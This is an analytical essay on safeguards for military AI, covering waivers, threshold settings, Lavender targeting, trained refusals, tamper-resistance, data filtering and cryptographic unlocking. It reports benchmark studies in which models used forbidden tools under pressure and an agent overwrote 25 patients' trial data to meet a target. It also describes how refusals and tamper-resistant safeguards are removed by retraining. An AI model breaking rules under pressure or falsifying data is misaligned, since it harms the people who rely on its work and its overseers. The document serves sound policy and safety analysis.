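Hospitals have the same problem with patient records. Privacy rules limit each record to the staff treating that patient, but a doctor without access may have to treat someone who arrives unconscious. Many systems therefore offer "break-glass" access, named after the pane over a fire alarm. The doctor sees a warning, gives a reason and gets the record immediately. The system logs the event so someone can review it later.

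This design relies almost entirely on the record, because users declare the emergency themselves and no other controls become stricter. If a hospital's normal access rules overlook ordinary work, such as moving a patient to another department or asking a colleague for advice, staff have to declare an exception to do their jobs.

Most exceptions in such a hospital would not be snooping. But staff who declared one several times a day would soon do it without thinking, and would probably pick whichever reason on the menu was quickest to select.

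Routine use would also make the review ineffective. If staff break the glass 100 times in a month and an auditor can check 200 cases, the auditor can check every use. With 100,000 uses, the auditor can check only 1 in 500, and a curious employee looking up a neighbor can expect to go unnoticed. Reasons picked from a menu would do little to help the auditor choose which cases to check. The log would still help improve the normal rules so that staff needed fewer exceptions.

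Even a well-run break-glass system suits only some kinds of harm. It lets people act first and answer for it afterward, which works when the act is small and the person will still be there to discipline. A hospital can dismiss an employee who reads a patient's file without a valid reason, but a review of a missile launch would come too late to undo the harm.

### Disciplined modes and standing loopholes

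The crisis modes differ most clearly in who can satisfy the trigger. A missile crew can't raise its own readiness level or stop other centers from vetoing its vote, but a hospital employee only has to pick a reason from a menu. The Patriot case is less obvious, because commanders had authority over the mode and no single operator was abusing it. But the commanders had no stated condition for leaving automatic mode, and by 2003 they no longer saw it as an exception.

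The compensating control has to work under the conditions that trigger the crisis mode. Adding a second missile crew does this fairly well, because extra officers are still useful in a war, even if fear spreads among them. Patriot relied on its operators' attention when they had the least time and information. The duty to consult the president in Eisenhower's instructions gave no protection once communications had failed.

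The missile rules contain a good model for checking a change of mode, though it comes from testing rather than crisis operations. Before a simulated launch, two people who did not prepare the silo must inspect it and confirm that the missile can't ignite. If anyone enters the launch tube afterward, the inspection must be repeated. A similar inspection would be useful at the end of a crisis mode, when tired crews could easily assume that someone else has reset the switches.

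Planners can also write down how often they expect people to use a mode. If they expect one use in five years and a unit reports one every month, either the trigger is too loose or the normal rules don't fit the work. Headquarters can look into this without accusing anyone of misconduct, which makes honest reports more likely. In the hospital example, such frequent use would suggest that the normal rules are the problem. For a weapon, one unexpected use should be enough to start an inquiry.

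## Written limits and adjustable settings in military AI

The missile force can enforce a crisis mode partly through physical objects, such as the launch panels that stay at the support base until headquarters sends them. Military AI has few such objects, and most of its safeguards are either promises or settings that someone can change from a keyboard.

### Where the safeguards sit

A military might use a system that searches drone video and phone records for possible targets, with a language model that summarizes the results for an intelligence officer. Policy limits what the force may use the system for, and a contract sets terms between the military and the company that supplies the model. The organization running the model can place text, called operator instructions, ahead of every request to steer the model's answers. A separate program, called a filter, can block certain requests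 or answers. The software reports a match only when its score is above a set confidence threshold. A person may also have to review each match before anyone acts on it.

| Safeguard | Who can change it | How fast | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Senior officials | Months, or one signature for a waiver | A document, perhaps classified |
| Contract terms | The government and the company | Weeks | An amendment, rarely public |
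| Operator instructions | Whoever administers the system | Minutes | An old version, if someone saved it |
| Filters | Whoever hosts the model | Minutes to hours | A configuration record |
| Confidence threshold | An administrator or analyst | Seconds | A log entry, if the software keeps one |
| Human review | The unit's commander | At once | None, if reviewers still click "approve" |

The times are approximate, and a careful program may keep better records. But most of these safeguards work like written rules, even those written in code. A filter is a technical lock only against people who can't switch it off. Refusals that a company trains into the model are harder to change on the spot.

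A small change in a threshold can greatly increase the share of people flagged by mistake. In a hypothetical case, software scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are fighters. At a strict threshold, it flags 1,000 fighters and 98 civilians, so about 9 percent of the list is wrong. At a lower threshold, it flags 1,600 fighters and 980 civilians, so 38 percent of the list is wrong. About 60 percent of the people added by the change are civilians. An officer who remembers the system as "about 90 percent accurate" would be relying on a figure that applied only to the old threshold.

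### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on AI in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each attack. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has never had a clear definition.

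Many autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or ask an operator. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials then check that the weapon has undergone realistic testing and a legal review, that training is adequate, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

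Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised defenses that target equipment, not people, and protect bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis probably fall under this exemption when used for missile defense. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or environment also requires a new review, though someone must first judge that the change is substantial.

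The largest gap concerns software that only proposes targets. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and they may use software to find, identify and prioritize targets as long as an operator selects the ones to attack. The directive sets no minimum for how long the operator must look at a proposed target or what else they must consult. Software that produces a target list might not even count as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would require new definitions.

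### What the urgent-need waiver removes

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it.

| The waiver can remove | The waiver leaves in force |
|---|---|
| Approval by senior officials before development and before fielding | Testing and verification of hardware and software |
| Their check that a legal review has taken place | The duty to conduct the legal review |
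| Their check that training and controls are adequate | The duty to train operators and to allow appropriate human judgment |
| A new senior review after a substantial change | Retesting to confirm that changes have not weakened critical safety features |

So the waiver leaves most of the duties alone and removes the officials who would notice that someone had neglected one.

The waiver is still a better exception than the emergency clause in the missile safety rules, because a commander in the field can't invoke it. But it is incomplete as a crisis mode. The directive names an authority and limits what it may relax, but doesn't define urgent need, require a compensating control, or say when a waiver expires. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

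How often the Pentagon has used it is unclear. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. As Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out, this could mean that no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or that any that met them had received a waiver.

These provisions date from January 2023 and may not last. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NSPM-11 also told agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct contrary to its policy. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that a waiver of this requirement lasts at most a year and must be reported to two of the president's assistants. The 2023 directive sets neither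 a time limit nor a reporting duty for an official who wants to skip a weapon's review.

### The 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). The strategy sets up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It lists obstacles in testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate.

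Directive 3000.09 is a policy rather than a statute, so the board, which answers to one of the under secretaries, might be able to waive testing that the directive doesn't let the deputy secretary waive. The strategy doesn't mention the directive, and the board may never try this. It could not waive the law of war. But if it can waive the testing, the limits on the urgent-need waiver hold only as long as the board chooses to leave them in place.

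The strategy also directs officials to approach trade-offs about risk "as if we were at war", and states that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In the commander's calculation, this sets the chance of urgent need at its wartime level for everyone, every day. A safeguard meant to come off only in a crisis then comes off in peacetime, and no calmer period follows in which to restore it. Hegseth's argument for this is that if rivals field better AI first, the loss may occur years before any shooting starts, and an office that takes 18 months to approve harmless software contributes to it. This is a much stronger argument for approving office tools faster than for testing weapons less.

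Frequent model replacement also makes thresholds harder to interpret. Under the strategy, the latest commercial models should be in service within 30 days of public release. A score of 0.8 from a new model may not mean the same thing as 0.8 from the old one, so the effective threshold can shift even if nobody changes the setting. The directive's retesting rule is meant to catch such changes in weapons, and retesting would need to keep up with the releases.

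Few people are available to do the checking. In February 2026, the Pentagon's independent weapons tester oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on one fast-track route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The administration then proposed cutting the tester's budget by two-thirds, Liang reports. An October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office responsible for ethical and reliable use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI, but 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete. Officials told the auditors that AI projects, including software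 for recognizing targets among those surveyed, did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

### Terms in company contracts

The strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military uses, and it gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to the Pentagon's contracts for AI services. A company's usage policy had been a second written limit, alongside the law, that the military could not change alone. Under the new language, the law sets the limit, and the military's own lawyers will usually be the first to say what the law allows.

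OpenAI and Google accepted versions of this language in 2026, OpenAI just as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached a crisis. OpenAI described its terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps control of its filters and other safety software, and cleared employees stay involved. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said that the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stood at signing, so loosening Directive 3000.09 later would not weaken the contract's limits. This is a sensible precaution. But the 2023 version of the directive requires appropriate human judgment, which is not obviously the same as human control, so the ban may cover less than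 it seems to.

The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use of its AI for any lawful government purpose and to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. The contract reportedly adds that the system should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If the report is accurate, the Pentagon must ask Google's engineers to change the settings, so the engineers would know about any change but have little ground to refuse it.

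The two accounts are not equally good evidence. OpenAI published its own description and some contract language, and it had an obvious interest in presenting the deal well. Google's terms come from a press report about a contract that the public can't read. Outsiders can't check how the filters are set today in either case.

### What Congress has tried to fix in law

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029, and the act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The notification requirement creates a record that the directive's own waiver clause lacks, but it doesn't give the committees a veto.

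The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026, in its draft of the fiscal 2027 act. According to Liang, the draft would write the senior review into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. It drew on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted humans to keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

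Putting the review in a statute would place it beyond the Barrier Removal Board's authority. The urgent-need exception might remain, since a law that copies the existing process could copy the waiver too. The House committee's version gives the Pentagon more discretion, and in the summer of 2026 Liang thought the Senate language faced an uncertain path. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

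### Israel's targeting rules after October 7, 2023

The best-documented wartime case comes from Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Two investigations describe it. Yuval Abraham's *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters* (2024), published by The New York Times, draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who helped choose, approve or strike targets.

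The human rules changed first. According to the Times, officers in earlier conflicts could sometimes risk killing up to five civilians in a strike, and only rarely ten or more. An order within hours of the attack let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20, including in strikes on thousands of ordinary fighters who had not been a priority before. Another order the next day let strikes endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day, and commanders removed that limit two days later. In November, the military halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when striking low-ranking fighters who posed no imminent threat. Abraham's sources separately gave limits of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

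The rules on checking also changed. Abraham describes Lavender as software that scored people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. Officers had used it only as an aid until about two weeks into the war, when staff examined a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. Commanders then let officers treat its output as sufficient. One source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly confirming that it was a man. At that pace, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

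If the sample was representative, some 3,700 people on the list were not militants. That figure depends on the threshold someone set for marking people, and this was the change in the software itself. Sources told Abraham that the number of people Lavender marked rose and fell with the threshold, and that with a broad definition of a Hamas operative it began to flag police and civil defense workers. Its training data had also included civil defense workers.

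| Reported change | Kind of change | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 civilians at risk per strike on ordinary fighters | Human rule | Strong: two investigations, with military records |
| Mid-ranking officers may approve such strikes | Human rule | Strong: records and many interviews |
| Review in about 20 seconds | Human practice | Moderate: anonymous officers, one investigation |
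| A lower or broader bar for marking a person | Software setting | Moderate: anonymous officers, one investigation |

The Israeli military told the Times that its rules had changed after October 7 but that its forces had consistently followed the law. It disputed far more of Abraham's account, saying that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The two descriptions overlap more than they seem to, since a database that combines sources into a ranking can serve as a target list if officers are told to trust it. They do conflict on independent examination, though the military could have required it in writing throughout while officers spent only 20 seconds on each target.

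This evidence doesn't establish how many deaths each change caused, but it does show how the changes compound. If officers lower a threshold so that a target list doubles, and also raise the limit from 5 civilians to 20, the rules permit eight times as much harm. The higher limit alone would quadruple the permitted harm, with no change to the software. The change that the military acknowledges was in human rules, so much of the harm would have occurred even with better software controls.

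### Settings and seals

An analyst with access to a menu can lower a military AI system's threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 in a few seconds, without breaking anything, and change it back before anyone looks. A missile officer, by contrast, has to break a numbered seal to reach a launch switch, and the next inspection will find the broken wire. The 1962 workaround at Malmstrom also took skilled people and tools.

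But software can log details that a seal can't, including a setting's old and new values, the time of the change and the name of the person who made it, at almost no cost. It can also record how long each reviewer had a file open. Abraham needed confidential sources to learn of the 20-second reviews, but a supervisor with such a log could have found the median review time in a minute. The Senate's proposed records of target selection would be a start, though they would be more useful if they included every change to a setting.

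A log helps only if the people it describes can't edit it. The investigation after Malmstrom was reportedly given altered evidence, and a log stored on the unit's own server would be easier to alter than paper. The log should go immediately to an office outside the unit's chain of command. That office also needs readers with the time and standing to object, and it is unlikely to have them when seven of ten oversight posts are empty. Israel's higher civilian limit was an authorized change, and a log would have recorded it that way.

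### Why some settings have to move

Locking every setting would be a mistake, because a setting that is right for one battlefield can be wrong for another. Suppose software recognizes 90 percent of enemy tanks and mistakes 5 percent of other vehicles for tanks. In a desert battle where half the vehicles are tanks, about 95 percent of its alerts are correct. Near a city where one vehicle in 50 is a tank, only about 27 percent of its alerts are correct. If a unit moved from the desert to the city with its alert threshold locked, most of its alerts would be for vehicles such as trucks and buses. Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, because their automatic mode was suited to a different mix of missiles and friendly aircraft from the one they faced.

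Enemies also adapt by changing their camouflage, imitating civilian traffic and learning what the software fails to detect. Directive 3000.09 therefore requires tests to show that algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This is a safety feature when a weapon has started to misidentify targets, because a lock that delayed reprogramming would also delay the correction.

In the city, the threshold needs to be raised, but a frightened unit will more often want to lower it. Software could let any operator raise a threshold or restore a filter immediately, but require approval from outside the unit to lower a threshold. This wouldn't suit every system, since a missile defense system set too cautiously can also get people killed, and some changes tighten one protection while loosening another. For a list of people to attack, though, it is usually obvious whether a change tightens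 or loosens the protections.

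## Safeguards trained into the model

An administrator can switch off a filter in minutes but cannot do the same to a refusal that a company has trained into the model. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then adjust the weights using examples of good and bad responses, until the good ones become much more likely. If the examples treat declining as the good response to a question about nerve gas, the model learns to decline but keeps whatever chemistry it learned earlier.

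*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, cites the argument that such training often adds only a behavioral "wrapper" to abilities that remain underneath. A trained refusal is therefore closer to a written rule than to a lock. A model that refuses a request could still carry it out, just as an officer who obeys the two-person rule could still turn the key. The refusal has one advantage over a written rule, since the user can't waive it just by deciding to.

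### Refusals as lockouts

Soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about explosives, ambushes and terrorist tactics, but a model trained for civilians may refuse to answer. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates as high as 98.2 percent in tests of 31 public models and 3 military ones, using questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces.

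*ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tests models on military law and rules, found far fewer refusals; the highest rate was 1.7 percent. This is probably because asking what the law of war permits sounds less alarming than asking how to attack. But the few refusals tended to be on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may engage and how they must handle detainees, so a commander who relied on such a model would meet refusals when an answer mattered most.

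The researchers behind the veterans' questions also altered a military version of an open OpenAI model so that it would refuse less. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, and its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 percent. If refusing had been closely tied to the model's other abilities, the change should have lowered its performance much more. The researchers want closed military models to have no refusals. As at Malmstrom, the system's legitimate owners have the best reason to remove the safeguard, and they also have the skill to do it.

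### Rules under pressure

A deadline in a model's instructions can change what it does, even though the model has no family or country at risk. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and in running AI systems that might copy themselves. Each job came with a safe tool and a forbidden one. The instructions named the forbidden tool and described the harm it would do.

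The safe tool always returned an error, and the model learned that the error was not its fault. The model could finish the job only by breaking the rule, so the right choice was to give up. The researchers then sent it up to 12 increasingly forceful messages. Depending on the run, the messages described shrinking deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to replace the model, offers of more power, or signs that nobody was checking. The early messages came from automated systems and the later ones from senior executives.

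| Model | Used the forbidden tool, no pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, tool has a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models correctly answered no in more than 99 percent of scenarios. The last column shows that most models were much more likely to use the tool when it had a bland name, even though its function and the warning were the same. This result is more worrying for a military user because military software is full of bland names.

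The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 percent partly reflects how the test works. A run without pressure has one round, while a run with pressure can have 13, so the model gets more chances to break the rule. If GPT-4o had a 4.7 percent chance of breaking the rule in each of 13 independent rounds, it would do so in about 47 percent of runs, almost exactly the observed rate. The same calculation gives 39 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half the observed rate, so pressure clearly mattered there. It probably mattered for GPT-4o too, because over 90 percent of its violations came immediately after a new message. For o3 the calculation gives 25 percent, well above the observed rate, which suggests that in most scenarios it would not have used the tool however many chances it had.

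In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of performance targets instead, and later updated their results with models from 2026. Their benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which a model works with files and commands on a simulated computer. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 eligible patients, but the database has only 30. Another 25 patients are ineligible because their test result is 10.5 and the limit is 10. One model called those results data entry errors, without any evidence, and overwrote all 25.

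Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok 4.20, and nine models were at 25 percent or more. Each scenario had one version that demanded a particular result and another that only offered an incentive for it. Violations were nearly as common with the incentive (about 29 percent of the models' pooled paired runs) as with the demand (about 34 percent). The rate for OpenAI's model rose from 6.3 percent in GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent in GPT-5.5, so newer versions were not always safer.

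ODCV-Bench has no version without a target, so it can't show how much the pressure added. Other AI models judged the runs, and no person checked their scores. Even the perfect record covers only 40 scenarios, and Li and colleagues calculate that the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9 percent. The setting also had effects that are hard to predict. Models manipulated data in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal article, but in 4.5 percent when preparing a very similar grant application.

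Neither benchmark involves a weapon or a real emergency, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in actual use. The results can't provide a failure rate for a targeting system, but they show that a model that can recite a rule may still break it.

Pressure also makes one AI model a less reliable check on another. If a message pushes one copy of a model into breaking a rule, it will probably do the same to other copies, because they all have the same weights. A second copy therefore offers much less protection than a second officer, whose fears come from different experiences than the first officer's.

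### Training meant to survive retraining

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, which researchers call fine-tuning. A company that runs its model in its own cloud can keep the weights to itself, but a military that wants to use a model on a ship or a cut-off base will usually need a copy of the weights, and can then retrain the model. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if it is hard to remove without ruining the model.

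The best-known early attempt is TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024). During training, the developers repeatedly simulated an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusted the weights so that the attack would achieve less. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, where guessing scores 25 percent. An unprotected model scored 70.5 percent. After retraining, models with older safeguards recovered to between 61 and 66 percent, but the TAR model reached only 35.2 percent on average. Most attacks made 500 adjustments to the weights. Across three subjects, the protection lowered the model's score on questions about other topics by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

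TAR did much worse when other people tested it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 models, five of which had added defenses, and searched for the most effective version of each attack. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. After tampering, every model scored at least 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general test. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but even before any attack, the model with TAR scored only about 18 percent on the general test, against 45 percent for the unprotected model, partly because it answered in the wrong format.

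The original figures concern dangerous knowledge, while the later ones concern refusals, which TAR's own developers had found it weaker at protecting. But Hossain and colleagues also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defenses survive thousands of steps, while outside testers usually defeat them within several hundred. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute also judged existing methods insufficient.

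Retraining can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. In the *TamperBench* tests, training on harmless material also made models more willing to answer harmful requests. An army that retrained a model on its own maintenance manuals might weaken the model's refusals without knowing it, so it would need to test them again.

### Leaving the knowledge out

If retraining revives knowledge that is still in the model, a developer can try to keep that knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats before training. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, between 8 and 9 percent of the total. In the milder version, during the last phase of training, a second program checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones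 back. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

The resulting models, with 6.9 billion weights each, withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of biology text related to the threat. That was over ten times as much retraining as the earlier methods tested could withstand. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Harmless retraining did not bring the knowledge back either, which would help an army that customizes its models.

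That much retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, and note that a comparable collection of documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. A defense ministry could easily afford that, though an amateur might not.

Later work has tried to make filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest models learned medicine as slowly as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less computing power. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting medical text while it learned everything else. They measured how much medical text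 each protected model needed to predict it as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method, in models with about 1 billion weights | Medical text needed to undo it | Added error on general text | Added error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering documents, then suppressing the subject after training | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
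| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Suppression during training made the model about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did, with little loss of general ability. The advantage was three times in the smallest model and grew with model size. Ability in biology fell more than in other subjects because biology overlaps with medicine. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the text used in the model's original training.

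Two studies of filtering documents reached very different figures, and much of the difference comes from their tests. One found that filtering survived 300 million tokens when the model was tested on questions about viruses, which require particular facts. The other found that 100,000 tokens were enough to undo it when the test was predicting medical text, which a model can do fairly well by picking up the vocabulary and style. The virus questions are closer to what a weapons designer would want, so the larger figure is probably the better guide, but it comes from the people who built the filtered models. Hossain and colleagues did not test this kind of defense.

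Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing facts. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the relevant passage came with the question. A military model that searches intelligence files would constantly receive such passages. An added safeguard made the models worse at using supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and supplied text at once.

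### A password in the weights

Developers can also train a model to show an ability only when the request contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to study whether safety testers could find hidden abilities. The models wrote code or solved math problems as well as they could when given the password, and otherwise imitated a much weaker model.

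Retraining on a few good examples was often enough to restore full performance without the password, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Recovery was less reliable when the examples were poor. Retraining that restored one ability could also restore others, including some locked behind different passwords, so a military could not safely use one model with a separate password for each level of clearance.

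A password-locked model has the same weakness as a PAL whose decoder only outputs yes or no, because the full ability is already present and only switched off. A longer password would not make the model any harder to retrain.

### Why a copied model defeats a limit on tries

Later PALs countered this kind of bypass with self-disablement, which ruins the weapon when someone tampers with it. The AI counterpart would be a model that loses its general abilities when someone tries to train away its safeguards. Self-Degraded Defense, one of the methods in *TamperBench*, aims to do this, but it did not usefully disable two of the models tested. After malicious retraining, their average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the unprotected versions, and they kept at least nine-tenths of their general score.

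Even a method that worked would protect only one copy. Unlike a thief who ruins a stolen bomb, a thief who ruins a stolen model can open another, undamaged copy of the file and try something else. The thief also learns from each failure what to avoid.

A limit on wrong passwords has the same problem. Ten tries at a four-digit code will rarely unlock a single stolen weapon, but a thief with 1,000 copies of a model can try all 10,000 codes, ten on each copy. In practice the thief would need only one copy and a way to reset the counter, which is also software on the thief's computer. The limit can hold only if the counter is in something the thief cannot copy, such as a secure chip.

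Copying does help the legitimate owner in one respect, because headquarters can replace a ruined model from a backup if the unit can still receive it. A disabled warhead has to go back to a factory, so designers could tolerate far more false alarms in a self-disabling model than in a self-disabling bomb.

### Knowledge the military may want later

Filtering gives strong negative control over the knowledge it removes, but no positive control. That is an acceptable trade-off for instructions on making a biological weapon, which a military that has renounced such weapons should never need. Even there, the boundary is hard to draw, because army doctors need to know about vaccines, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) notes that vaccine production and weapons development draw on overlapping knowledge.

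Filtering the training data is a poor way to restrict an ability that the military wants locked in peacetime and available in war, such as planning cyberattacks. If commanders needed the ability in a crisis, they would have to gather the missing material, retrain the model and test it while the enemy was moving. They would probably keep an unfiltered model in reserve instead, and the safeguard would then depend on the controls on access to that model.

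Filtering also can't remove some military abilities, because they don't come from a separate body of text. Software that proposes targets has to recognize vehicles, compare reports and rank possibilities, and a logistics officer needs the same skills. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as willingness to comply with a harmful request. Although filtering can keep a model from learning how to modify a virus, it can't make the model wait for authorization before naming a target.

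For a model that stays on a provider's computers, the same researchers suggest leaving sensitive knowledge out of the weights and keeping it in a separate database that trusted users can access. This makes use of the weakness with supplied text, and the provider can later withdraw access to the database.

Other researchers put the knowledge in a removable part of the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training that steers knowledge of a subject into designated weights, which developers can then delete. In tests on biology articles from Wikipedia, this method did less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, and the removed knowledge was hard to restore by retraining. However, the method made training less efficient. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* extends the approach to several subjects, so that one training run yields versions of a model with different abilities.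 One test model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language. The largest model tested had 5 billion weights, so it is uncertain how well the method would work in much bigger models.

A removable module is the closest thing in the weights to the launch panels that missile crews normally leave at the support base. A unit without the module lacks the ability and can't regain it by persuading the model to ignore a rule. But the module is a file, so headquarters can't be sure that no copy remains after a unit returns it.

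## Hardware and cryptographic locks on AI capabilities

Encryption makes leftover copies of a model or module much less dangerous, because an encrypted file is useless to anyone without the key. Headquarters can focus on protecting the key instead of tracking every copy of the file. It also has to make sure the unit doesn't keep the key or the decrypted weights after the need has passed.

### One unlock from start to finish

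Suppose an army server at a forward base holds a module for planning cyberattacks. The server contains a secure chip designed to keep secrets even from the people who run the machine. The unit there wants to use the module for 12 hours.

1. Before delivery, headquarters encrypts the module's weights. The unit has the file but not the key.
2. When the unit asks for access, an outside authority sends the server a random number. The secure chip computes a fingerprint of the software that the server has loaded, which changes if anyone alters even one character. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with a private key that never leaves it. Engineers call this signed statement an attestation, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old one.
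3. The authority compares the fingerprint with its list of approved software, confirms who is asking, and decides whether the request is justified. Several officers may have to agree, as with split unlock codes.
4. The authority sends a signed permission that names the server, the module and an expiry time. The decryption key comes with it, encrypted so that only that secure chip can open it.
5. The chip checks the signature and the time, decrypts the weights in protected memory, and runs the module. When the permission expires, it erases the key and the decrypted weights.

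| Step | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Encrypted storage | Nobody kept an unencrypted copy during training or delivery |
| Attestation | Nobody has extracted the chip's private key, and the approved software has no flaw that leaks the weights |
| Outside check | The unit can reach the authority, and the authority can recognize a bad request |
| Signed permission | Nobody has stolen the authority's signing key, and the chip's clock is right |
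| Use and erasure | The protected memory stays protected, and the chip really erases what it should |

The permission contains a decryption key instead of a yes or no, so an attacker gains nothing by altering the software to skip the check.

An attestation shows the authority which software the server is running, but not who is operating it or what they will do with the module's output. A captured server running the approved software will still produce a valid attestation, so the authority needs a separate way to identify the people asking for permission. That permission only enables the unit to use the module. The order to attack is a separate message, as it is in the nuclear forces.

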